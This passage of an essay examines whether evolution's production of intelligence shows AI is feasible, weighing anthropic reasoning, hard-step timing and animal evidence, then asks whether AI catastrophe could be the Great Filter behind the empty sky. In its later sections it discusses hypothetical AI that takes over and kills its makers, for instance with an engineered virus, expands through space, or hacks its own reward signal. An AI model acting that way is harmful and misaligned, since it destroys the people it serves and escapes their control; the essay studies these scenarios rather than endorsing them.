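|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | $10^{34}$ to $10^{35}$ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | $10^{37}$ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | $10^{40}$ |
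| Neuron divided into many compartments | $10^9$ to $10^{10}$ | $10^{43}$ to $10^{44}$ |

The range printed in the paper is $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$. The upper end agrees with the inputs, but the lower end should be $10^{34}$, a thousand times higher. The correction supports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion. The fastest computer they knew of ran at $10^{16}$ FLOPS, and they assumed that computing power grows tenfold every 6.7 years. After a century, that gives about $10^{31}$, which just reaches the printed lower end but is a thousand times below the correct one.

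Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Evolution uses much of its selection power on contests between immune systems and parasites, keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and often selects against intelligence because brains use so much energy. A well-designed test of intelligence might also take far less computing than simulating an animal's whole life. Shulman and Bostrom say no one knows whether the savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction from $10^{34}$ to $10^{16}$ would require savings of 18 orders of magnitude, and a reduction from $10^{44}$ to $10^{16}$ would require 28. They doubt that the argument from evolutionary algorithms can succeed.

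The estimate also assumes that simulating one planet's history would be enough to produce intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life, engineers should expect to simulate about a million such histories. Both versions of the argument therefore depend on the second premise, that intelligence was not hard to evolve.

### Why "evolution did it" is not enough

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple designs for intelligence and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, so most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life produces human-level intelligence. In both cases, every species intelligent enough to ask will find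 that evolution produced it. We therefore seem unable to infer which possibility is true from the fact that we evolved alone.

In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. An intelligent species could easily have evolved on a planet without sonar, so finding sonar on ours is a reason to think it isn't extremely hard to evolve. The same reasoning works for most traits, but not for intelligence, because any intelligent species will find intelligence on its own planet, however hard it is to evolve.

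How much our existence shows about the difficulty of AI depends on a disputed question about probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. The question is how likely heads is if you know this set-up and find that your room number is 10 or lower.

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random observer from your reference class, which here is everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails. Finding yourself there therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails.

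Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. Tails would create a hundred times as many people as heads, so it starts out a hundred times as likely. Learning your room number then cancels this advantage exactly.

| | Chance of heads before you see the room number | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
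| SIA with SSA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, with intelligent species or their members as the reference class, our existence is equally expected under Hard and Non-hard Intelligence. Under SIA, our existence favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of $10^{1000}$, because that many times more planets would have people like us if it were true. Even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, someone who accepted SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence was false.

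### The trouble with SIA

Even under SIA, two observations count against the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence usually appeared within a few million years, few planets would resemble Earth, where it took 4.5 billion. We also see no sign of other civilizations, which is hard to explain if the universe is crowded with them. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) calls this problem "an SIA-fueled version of the Fermi paradox". Both observations can be consistent with SIA if intelligence is common but slow to evolve, and if something stops it from spreading.

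One argument for SIA comes from betting. If everyone in the coin-toss case bets on tails before seeing a room number, an average of 500 people win, compared with five if everyone bets on heads. But counting winners this way gives extra weight to outcomes with more gamblers, and whether to do that is the point in dispute.

Many people object that SIA settles questions about biology and cosmology almost without evidence. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many people like us must become certain that we live in one. A slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation can also grow to near certainty, because an advanced civilization could run enormous numbers of simulated people with our experiences.

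Brewer and colleagues propose an alternative, which they call Full Indexical Conditioning. They imagine a reasoner, Alice, with a particular set of memories, and ask how likely it is both that Alice exists and that she is the one selected from all the observers who exist. In a more crowded universe, someone with exactly her memories is more likely to exist, but she is less likely to be the one selected. The two effects cancel. What remains is the probability that anyone exists at all, which is

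$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

where $N$ is the number of places where observers could arise and $p$ is the chance that they do so at each.

Without the selection step, Alice could start by giving equal weight to every power of ten for the chance of life on a planet, and become 99.9 per cent sure that the chance was above one in a thousand just because she exists. With the step, her existence is evidence only against values of $p$ below about $1/N$. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class does not change the conclusion as long as the class is large enough for the question, although they leave a formal treatment for later.

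Their formula also limits how hard intelligence could be. Lapi and colleagues estimated that the observable universe contains $10^{18}$ habitable Earths. If the chance of intelligence evolving on each is one in $10^{1000}$, the chance that it evolves on any of them is about one in $10^{982}$. Hard Intelligence therefore remains plausible only if the universe extends far enough beyond what we can see to contain about $10^{1000}$ suitable planets. Nobody knows whether it does. Someone who thinks there is one chance in ten that it does should reduce the odds of Hard Intelligence tenfold. This reduction is much smaller than SIA's factor of $10^{1000}$, so the details of the evolutionary record can still affect the conclusion.

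### Octopuses, crows and elephants

SSA lets us learn from anything that observers didn't need in order to exist. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages, is especially useful. Octopuses, for example, didn't have to become intelligent for us to be here asking about intelligence, whereas our own ancestors did.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, hide food and deceive potential thieves. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a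 tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number, and one review ranks them equal to the great apes.

These cases make it hard to believe that learning, memory and tool use were extremely unlikely to evolve from simple nervous systems. They are weaker evidence about how hard human intelligence was to evolve, because similar behaviour can come from different designs. Chess programs beat every human player, but making one bigger would not turn it into a general intelligence. An octopus's brain might likewise have a design that works well at its present size but could not be scaled up to human-level intelligence.

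Shared ancestry also limits how independent the cases are. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had. The wormlike common ancestor of octopuses, crows and humans may similarly have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible later. If that feature was a fluke, all three benefited from the same luck. Crows and elephants may also share a more recent fluke with us, if large brains became common in birds and mammals only because an asteroid removed the dinosaurs. In that case their intelligence was not entirely independent of ours, although the asteroid would not explain the intelligence of octopuses.

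No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so convergent evolution can't show that the final steps to it were easy. But the absence of other such species isn't strong evidence that those steps were hard, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following.

Shulman sees three ways to read the animal evidence. First, human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once nervous systems exist. Second, there may be a hard step between animals like crows or chimpanzees and humans. Third, the common ancestor may have had a kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend. Timing helps to assess the second reading because it limits how many hard steps could have occurred recently in our ancestry.

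### How many hard steps could be recent?

In Carter's model, with seven hard steps and the last one just completed, the other six fall at random over the Earth's previous 4.5 billion years. Our line separated from the chimpanzees' about 6 million years ago. The chance that any of the six fell since then is about

$$6 \times \frac{0.006}{4.5} = 0.008$$

or 0.8 per cent. At most one hard step is therefore likely to lie between that ancestor and us. Even if all six had to fit into the 400 million years since oxygen reached about its present level, the chance would be only about 9 per cent.

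Timing is weaker evidence against a second hard step over longer periods. Primates appeared 55 to 85 million years ago, and the chance of a second hard step since then is roughly 7 to 11 per cent. For the 560 million years since the ancestor we share with octopuses, the chance is about 55 per cent, so most of our confidence about that period has to come from evidence about the animals rather than from timing.

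Timing is also evidence against a long series of lucky improvements. With a hundred hard steps, the chance of finishing as early as we did would be $(4.5/5.6)^{100}$, or about three in ten billion. But timing gives almost no information about how difficult any single step was, because the rates cancel in Carter's formula.

Shulman and Bostrom point out another gap. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but almost always in a form that can't be scaled up, and the first form to appear might prevent others from evolving. Intelligence would then be rare, but on the planets where it did evolve, the timing would look normal. This resembles Hanson's try-once step, except that whether intelligence can evolve depends on the planet's first nervous systems rather than its geology.

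They conclude that, under SSA, the evidence gives the evolutionary argument perhaps moderate support. That seems fair for the evolution of clever animals from simple nervous systems, but there could still have been a single very hard step to human intelligence. Chalmers reached a similarly cautious view in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He was fairly sympathetic to SIA and accepted octopuses as evidence, but gave the argument a secondary role because he worried about luck and complexity. He relied mainly on the prospect of emulating a human brain, which does not require us to know how likely brains were to evolve.

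### Which difficulties engineers inherit

The obstacles evolution faced bear on the difficulty of AI only if engineers face them too. Building AI doesn't require a large moon, a stable climate or a planet with the right amount of water. Engineers don't have to evolve complex cells or multicellular bodies, and because computers run on electricity, they don't have to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get energy. However improbable the origin of life was, it doesn't make AI any harder to build.

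Difficulties in brain design, however, could carry over to AI. If the only workable designs for intelligence are rare and isolated, engineers have to find one of them just as evolution did. Even the early history of brains may matter, because the first neurons could have had some subtle property that computer models leave out. But engineers, unlike evolution, can study living nervous systems, including any features that evolution found by luck.

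By using theory and planning, twentieth-century engineers also achieved within decades things that evolution never produced, such as nuclear fission and supersonic flight. Shulman therefore treats evolution as an upper limit on difficulty, because if blind search can find something with reasonable effort, intelligent search should need less. This limit is useful only if evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. If it took $10^{1000}$ planets to produce intelligence, the limit is too high to suggest that AI is feasible, though engineers might still find AI easy to build.

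### What AI progress adds

In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Sixteen years later, engineers have made a lot of progress towards it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organization METR that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR originally found that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every four months. The new results include much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

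Progress has been more uneven on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Shulman and Bostrom defined human-level AI as matching or exceeding people in virtually all domains, and these results suggest that models still fall short in some.

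Engineers have got this far without rerunning evolution, and no computer comes close to $10^{34}$ FLOPS. Their progress strongly supports the premise that building intelligence is not extremely difficult for them. It also makes the evolutionary argument less useful for forecasting, because direct evidence of what engineers can do is better than an inference from worms and octopuses.

The success of today's AI models is little evidence that intelligence was easy to evolve, because the models learn from enormous amounts of text written by people. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one living planet in $10^{1000}$. The few civilizations that exist will still have libraries, and if a library is enough to train a capable machine, all of them can build one. The same would be true if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. Success at learning from text is therefore about equally likely in both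 cases, and the selection effect that weakened the original argument applies here too. If language was the main barrier to intelligence, as Prokopenko and colleagues argue, these models did not have to develop it from scratch, because they learned from people who already had it.

AI progress counts somewhat against the claim that no smooth path leads to intelligence, because training has produced wide-ranging abilities through many small adjustments to neural networks. But a path can be smooth for training without being smooth for evolution, since a model learning from text can imitate examples of finished reasoning, which our ancestors didn't have before people began to reason.

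Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, depends less on imitation. Newsroom America credits it with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Even in these fields, models usually start with what they learned from text, and engineers choose problems that exercise the skills they want. Natural selection, by contrast, rewarded survival and reproduction, and a larger brain often hindered these more than it helped.

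If a machine became comparably intelligent in a simulated world that rewarded only survival, without any human-made text, that would be much better evidence that brains like ours are easy to evolve. We would still learn nothing from it about how often planets produce life or complex cells, because its makers would have skipped both steps.

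## Does AI catastrophe explain the silence?

Rare planets or hard steps would explain why we see no other civilizations. So would a disaster that ends nearly every civilization soon after it reaches our stage. Several writers have suggested that this disaster is AI that civilizations build themselves.

### The Great Filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, listed nine stages on the way from dead matter to a civilization spreading through space:

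1. the right star system, including organic molecules;
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA;
3. simple single-celled life;
4. complex single-celled life;
5. sexual reproduction;
6. multicellular life;
7. tool-using animals with big brains;
8. our present stage;
9. an explosion of colonization.

As far as we can tell, nothing in the visible universe has reached the ninth stage, so at least one of these steps must be very improbable. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter becomes a civilization spreading visibly through space.

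The argument assumes that some civilizations would spread if they could. Hanson defends this by pointing to competition on Earth, where a few members of one species can fill an empty niche even if every other creature stays where it is. Even people who spent their lives in virtual reality would want more matter and energy for their computers. Colonists who collected much of a star's light would change its appearance, but astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see very well without colonists.

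If the filter is early, before the stage humanity has reached, we have already been lucky, but if it is late, almost every civilization like ours fails to spread and we should expect to fail too. Evidence of life elsewhere could therefore be bad news. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in an article also called *The Great Filter*, recall that Bostrom hoped Mars would turn out to be sterile. If life had begun there independently, the first few stages would probably be easy, and more of the filter would have to lie in the later ones.

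Even a mostly early filter could leave us in danger. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, starts from more than $10^{20}$ visible stars, none of which has produced a visible interstellar civilization. If a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, lies ahead of us, our chance of spreading is at most one in a hundred. Wilman and colleagues describe a filter with eleven steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, which gives a combined chance of $10^{-22}$ per star, or about one success in the observable universe. One of the steps is avoiding self-destruction, so we could have passed the other ten and still have only a 1 per cent chance of passing that one.

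### Why SIA points to a late filter

In 2010 Katja Grace argued that anyone who accepts SIA, the rule that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, should expect a late filter. An early filter leaves few civilizations at our stage, while a late one lets many reach it before they fail. Suppose you give a late filter a probability of only 0.1 per cent, but think it would mean a million times as many observers like us. Under SIA, the odds in its favour become

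$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 10^6 \approx 1{,}000$$

to 1. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead*, uses a smaller example with three equally likely worlds of three planets each. In two of the worlds the filter comes early, and one planet reaches our stage. In the third it comes late, and all three do. SIA turns odds of 1:1:1 into 1:1:3, so the late filter's probability rises from a third to three-fifths.

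Hanson had liked SIA partly because it blocks the doomsday argument, which says that humanity will probably end soon because most people in a growing population live shortly before its end. After reading Grace, he wrote in *Very Bad News* that he had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity. Grace then argued in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* that SSA also tends to favour larger filters ahead. That result depends on whether the reference class includes people who live after the coming dangers. If it does, a large late filter means there are fewer of them, so it is less surprising that we live before the dangers. If the class contains only observers at our own stage, SSA does not favour larger filters ahead.

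The usual objections to SIA are one reason to resist the argument. But the conclusion is doubtful even for people who accept SIA, because the boost SIA gives a hypothesis depends on the number of observers at our stage, not on what happens to them later. A galaxy full of civilizations that survive unnoticed gets the same million-fold boost as a galaxy full of civilizations that die.

Simulations cause a further problem, as the title of *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* indicates. SIA also favours hypotheses on which some civilizations survive and simulate people like us, and if they do, we are probably simulated. The empty sky would then be part of the simulation and would be weak evidence of what happens to civilizations outside it. In a discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, one modeller reports that SIA no longer implies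 doom once the model includes simulations of people like us. SIA's supporters can't consistently count extra aliens but refuse to count extra simulations. The many people who will find this result too strange to believe therefore have a reason to doubt SIA, and the odds of 1,000 to 1 depend on SIA.

### Ćirković's map of the explanations

Ćirković's book *The Great Silence* (2018) sorts 36 proposed explanations into four families. He had set out most of the scheme in 2009, when he argued that the silence is paradoxical only if we make certain assumptions. Realism is the assumption that the universe is much as we observe it, so the apparent absence of aliens is genuine; Copernicanism, that the Earth and its inhabitants are typical; and gradualism, that the processes we see today also shaped the past, without great interruptions. He also assumes naturalism, which excludes supernatural causes.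 According to CERN Courier's 2018 review of the book, three of the families each drop one assumption, and the fourth relies on universal physical, economic or metabolic limits.

| Family | Assumption dropped | Answer to "Where is everybody?" | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solipsist | Realism | They are here, or have been | Advanced civilizations hide from us, as if we lived in a zoo |
| Rare Earth | Copernicanism | They do not exist | Few planets stay habitable for long enough |
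| Neocatastrophic | Gradualism | Something has stopped or delayed them | Bursts of radiation keep setting life back |
| Logistic | None of these | Spreading is too difficult or costly | Fast-growing civilizations run out of resources |

Ćirković also applies the astronomer David Brin's test of non-exclusivity, which favours explanations that need few separate causes. Nuclear war would explain the silence only if every civilization had its own, and their politics are unrelated. If a thousand civilizations arise and each has a 99 per cent chance of destroying itself, about ten will survive, and one is enough to fill the galaxy. For an even chance that none survives, each must have at least a 99.93 per cent chance of destroying itself.

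Gamma-ray bursts do much better by this test, because a single explosion can harm life across thousands of light-years. Ćirković thought gradualism the easiest assumption to give up, and favoured the idea that such bursts kept resetting evolution until they became less frequent. Many civilizations would then be reaching our stage at about the same time, with no late filter ahead of them. The rates reported by Wilman and colleagues make this hard to believe. They estimate that catastrophic bursts struck the Earth about once per billion years when it formed, and that the rate is now about 0.2 per billion years. Even at the higher rate, 37 per cent of planets would escape a burst in any given billion years. Water would also protect life in the sea. The rate was probably higher in the galaxy's outskirts, and Wilman and colleagues want new simulations to settle the question.

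#### How Rare Earth explanations fare

Two reviewers of Milan Ćirković's *The Great Silence* seem to disagree about its verdict on Rare Earth explanations. The astronomer Jason Wright (2018), in a review titled *Milan M. Ćirković*, reports that Ćirković thinks they have lost nearly all credibility. The novelist Damien Broderick (2019) reports that Ćirković grades the book's explanations from A to F, and that the highest grade he gives, an A-minus, goes to the "Gaian Window". Ćirković classes the Gaian Window as a Rare Earth explanation.

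The two reports are compatible. Wright says that Rare Earth explanations lost credibility because astrobiologists have narrowed the uncertainty about quantities such as how often life begins. The Gaian Window allows life to begin easily but makes it unlikely to last. Wilman and colleagues describe a closely related idea, the Gaian bottleneck, in which a young planet soon becomes uninhabitable unless life spreads quickly enough to help regulate the climate. Life could do this, for example, by speeding up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. If the bottleneck idea is right, astronomers should find very few planets that are habitable but lifeless.

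The Gaian Window also avoids an objection that Ćirković had made to Ward and Brownlee's list of conditions, because it replaces the list with a single process. He argued that we can't imagine removing Jupiter while keeping everything else the same, since both planets formed in one system and without Jupiter there might have been no Earth. Under the Gaian Window, microbes would die out early on most planets, which is a more pessimistic view than Ward and Brownlee's.

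#### What he wrote about AI

Ćirković mentions AI briefly in the 2009 paper, where he lists the misuse of AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and geoengineering as ways for civilizations to destroy themselves. He says that all of these do badly on the non-exclusivity test. The category reappears in the book as "Self-Destruction, Advanced Version".

AI catastrophe is a slightly better explanation than this test suggests. Civilizations that never meet could still fail for the same reason if a superintelligent machine is equally hard to control everywhere. But to explain the silence, the failure rate would still have to be close to 100 per cent, even among civilizations that were unusually careful or decided not to build such a machine.

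Two of his other categories also involve advanced machines. In the "deadly probes" explanation, one civilization releases self-replicating spacecraft that destroy the others, either because it built them as weapons or because a copying error made them dangerous. This passes the test, since a single release could silence the whole galaxy. Hanson objects that such probes would do better to colonize the systems they visited, which would give them more probes and leave less for rivals, and that we would see the colonies. In the "transcendence" explanation, civilizations turn into something we wouldn't recognize, perhaps after a sudden acceleration in technology. Ćirković considered this too vague to judge whether it resolves the paradox.

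### Garrett's version of AI doom

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter*, put the question to the intelligence community. The radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that AI develops much faster than space travel, so a civilization will probably face superintelligence while it still lives on one planet. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons and start a nuclear war by accident, or a superintelligent system might later decide that its makers used too much energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus. A civilization spread over several planets could survive the loss of one and learn from it, but Garrett expects few to get that far. He estimates that civilizations communicate by radio for only 100 to 200 years.

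He then applies the Drake equation. The factors for stars and planets multiply to about 0.1. For the chances of life, intelligence and technology he uses another 0.1, which he calls optimistic, and this gives

$$N \approx 0.01\,L$$

where $L$ is a civilization's lifetime in years and $N$ is the number communicating at any one time. With $L$ between 100 and 200, $N$ is 1 or 2. Garrett concludes that short lifetimes are consistent with the failure to detect any signals.

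A short life explains why few civilizations are transmitting now, but not why none ever spread. The same figures imply that a new civilization appears in the galaxy every hundred years, or about 100 million in ten billion years. Even if the first took several billion years to appear, there would still have been tens of millions. For an even chance that none of 100 million civilizations spread, each must have less than about one chance in 140 million of doing so. Garrett also notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below his optimistic 0.1. If they are right, the galaxy is nearly empty anyway, and AI catastrophe isn't needed to explain the silence.

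### Why we should be able to see the AI

The main objection is that an AI powerful enough to destroy its makers could itself spread through space. Grace developed this point in 2010, and Hanson repeated it in *Beware future filters*. Both argue that a hostile AI that left a visible mark on the universe can't be part of a late filter, because we would see the results. Such an AI would count as having reached Hanson's ninth stage, even if it destroyed the species that built it.

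Suppose that $n$ civilizations close enough for us to see have built advanced AI, and that each had a chance $p$ of producing one that expands visibly. The chance that we see nothing is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each of $n$ civilizations independently has a probability $p$ of producing an AI visible from Earth, the chance that we would see none is $(1-p)^n$. With a hundred civilizations and a 10 per cent probability for each, that chance is about one in 38,000. The silence therefore suggests that either $n$ or $p$ is very small. This applies whether the AI is hostile or friendly, because both kinds would be visible.

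*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" is short for "unfriendly AI") argues that the more confident you are that AI usually takes over and expands, the rarer you should think civilizations like ours are, which means the filter comes early. One commenter replied that this was already the standard view at the Singularity Institute, then a leading centre of work on the dangers of AI.

None of this shows that AI is safe. If only one planet in $10^{100}$ produces intelligent life, the sky will look empty whether nine out of ten intelligent species die because of their own AI or all of them survive.

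#### Could the AI die or stay quiet?

Defenders of the AI-doom explanation can reply that the AI is destroyed too. Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to interstellar travel, but suggests that a catastrophe could end both the biological civilization and its successor. His example of nuclear war is the clearest case, since it could happen before any machine could survive alone. Wilman and colleagues consider it more speculative that a superintelligence would endanger itself. To explain the silence, superintelligences would almost always have to be destroyed before launching a successful probe.

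Hanson also doubts that most disasters would destroy all advanced life, and if some survived, other primates or mammals might evolve intelligence again. This is especially a problem for the AI-doom explanation, which requires intelligence to evolve often. If it does, it should evolve again on a planet with hundreds of millions of habitable years left.

The AI might instead survive but have no wish to expand. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggests a machine that learns to stimulate its own reward signal and then wants nothing else. Such a machine would still have reasons to gather energy and protect itself, and some of those would be reasons to go into space. Ćirković and Robert Bradbury expected advanced civilizations, most of them made up of machines or uploaded minds, to move to the cold outer edge of the galaxy, where computers can run more efficiently. Ćirković admits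 that this explanation partly fails his own test, since it assumes that nearly all such civilizations value efficiency above all else.

An AI could also go unseen by expanding quickly. If it crosses 100,000 light-years at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, it arrives only about a hundred years after the light from its departure. At half the speed of light, the warning would last 100,000 years. Very few civilizations would see a fast enough expansion before it reached them, and no new ones would arise in the places it had taken over, so anyone still able to look would usually see no sign of it.

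This reply explains why we would find ourselves somewhere the machines haven't reached, but not why such a place still exists. Most Earth-like planets are much older than ours. If civilizations were common and their machines spread at nearly the speed of light, the machines should have filled the galaxy long ago, and most civilizations with empty skies would have lived much earlier than we do.

### Is there anything to explain?

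All these explanations start from the claim that the galaxy is silent. Wright thinks astronomers don't know this, because they have hardly begun to search. He says Ćirković assumes without justification that some ancient civilization would by now be using a large share of the galaxy's energy, and that we would have noticed. Wright suggests it may be impractical to surround a star with enough solar collectors to capture nearly all its light.

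A new model supports him on signals. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) follow planets as they move, with occasional setbacks, through four stages from lifeless to able to communicate across space. They then calculate the chance that a signal from any of these planets would have reached Earth in the roughly 65 years we have been able to receive one. The median chance is below 42 per cent across a wide range of assumptions, and below 6 per cent if other planets take about as long as Earth did to pass through these stages. They allow signals a range of hundreds of light-years. By their formula, about 460,000 stars lie within 300 light-years, or roughly one in 220,000 of the galaxy's stars.

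But their civilizations send signals and never travel. Wilman and colleagues answer critics like Wright by pointing out that Hanson's last stage is an explosion of colonization, which we would have noticed without a special search. This seems right for the most dramatic kinds of colonization, such as dismantling Jupiter, which is still intact. Hanson concedes, however, that small colonies in the asteroid belt would be hard to detect, so the evidence is much weaker against an AI that uses few resources than against one that rebuilds whole solar systems.

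The other challenge is that the galaxy's emptiness is unsurprising. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that estimates of the number of civilizations understate how uncertain we are. According to *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, they suggest more than 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about how often life begins, and find that what scientists know is compatible with a high chance that we are alone in the universe.

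Suppose, as a simplified example, that the chance of a star producing a civilization could be anything from $10^{-31}$ to $10^{-1}$, with every power of ten equally likely. In a galaxy of $10^{11}$ stars, the average number of civilizations is then about 145 million, which makes the silence look astonishing. But that average comes almost entirely from the highest values in the range, and there is a two-thirds chance that the expected number is less than one.

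This limits how much we can learn about AI from the silence. If we already expected a two-thirds chance of seeing nothing, then seeing nothing can multiply the probability of any explanation by at most 1.5. Someone who gave a 10 per cent chance that AI destroys nearly every civilization should now give it at most 15 per cent. SIA would change that calculation because it nearly rules out the pessimistic end of the range, but it would also bring back the simulations.
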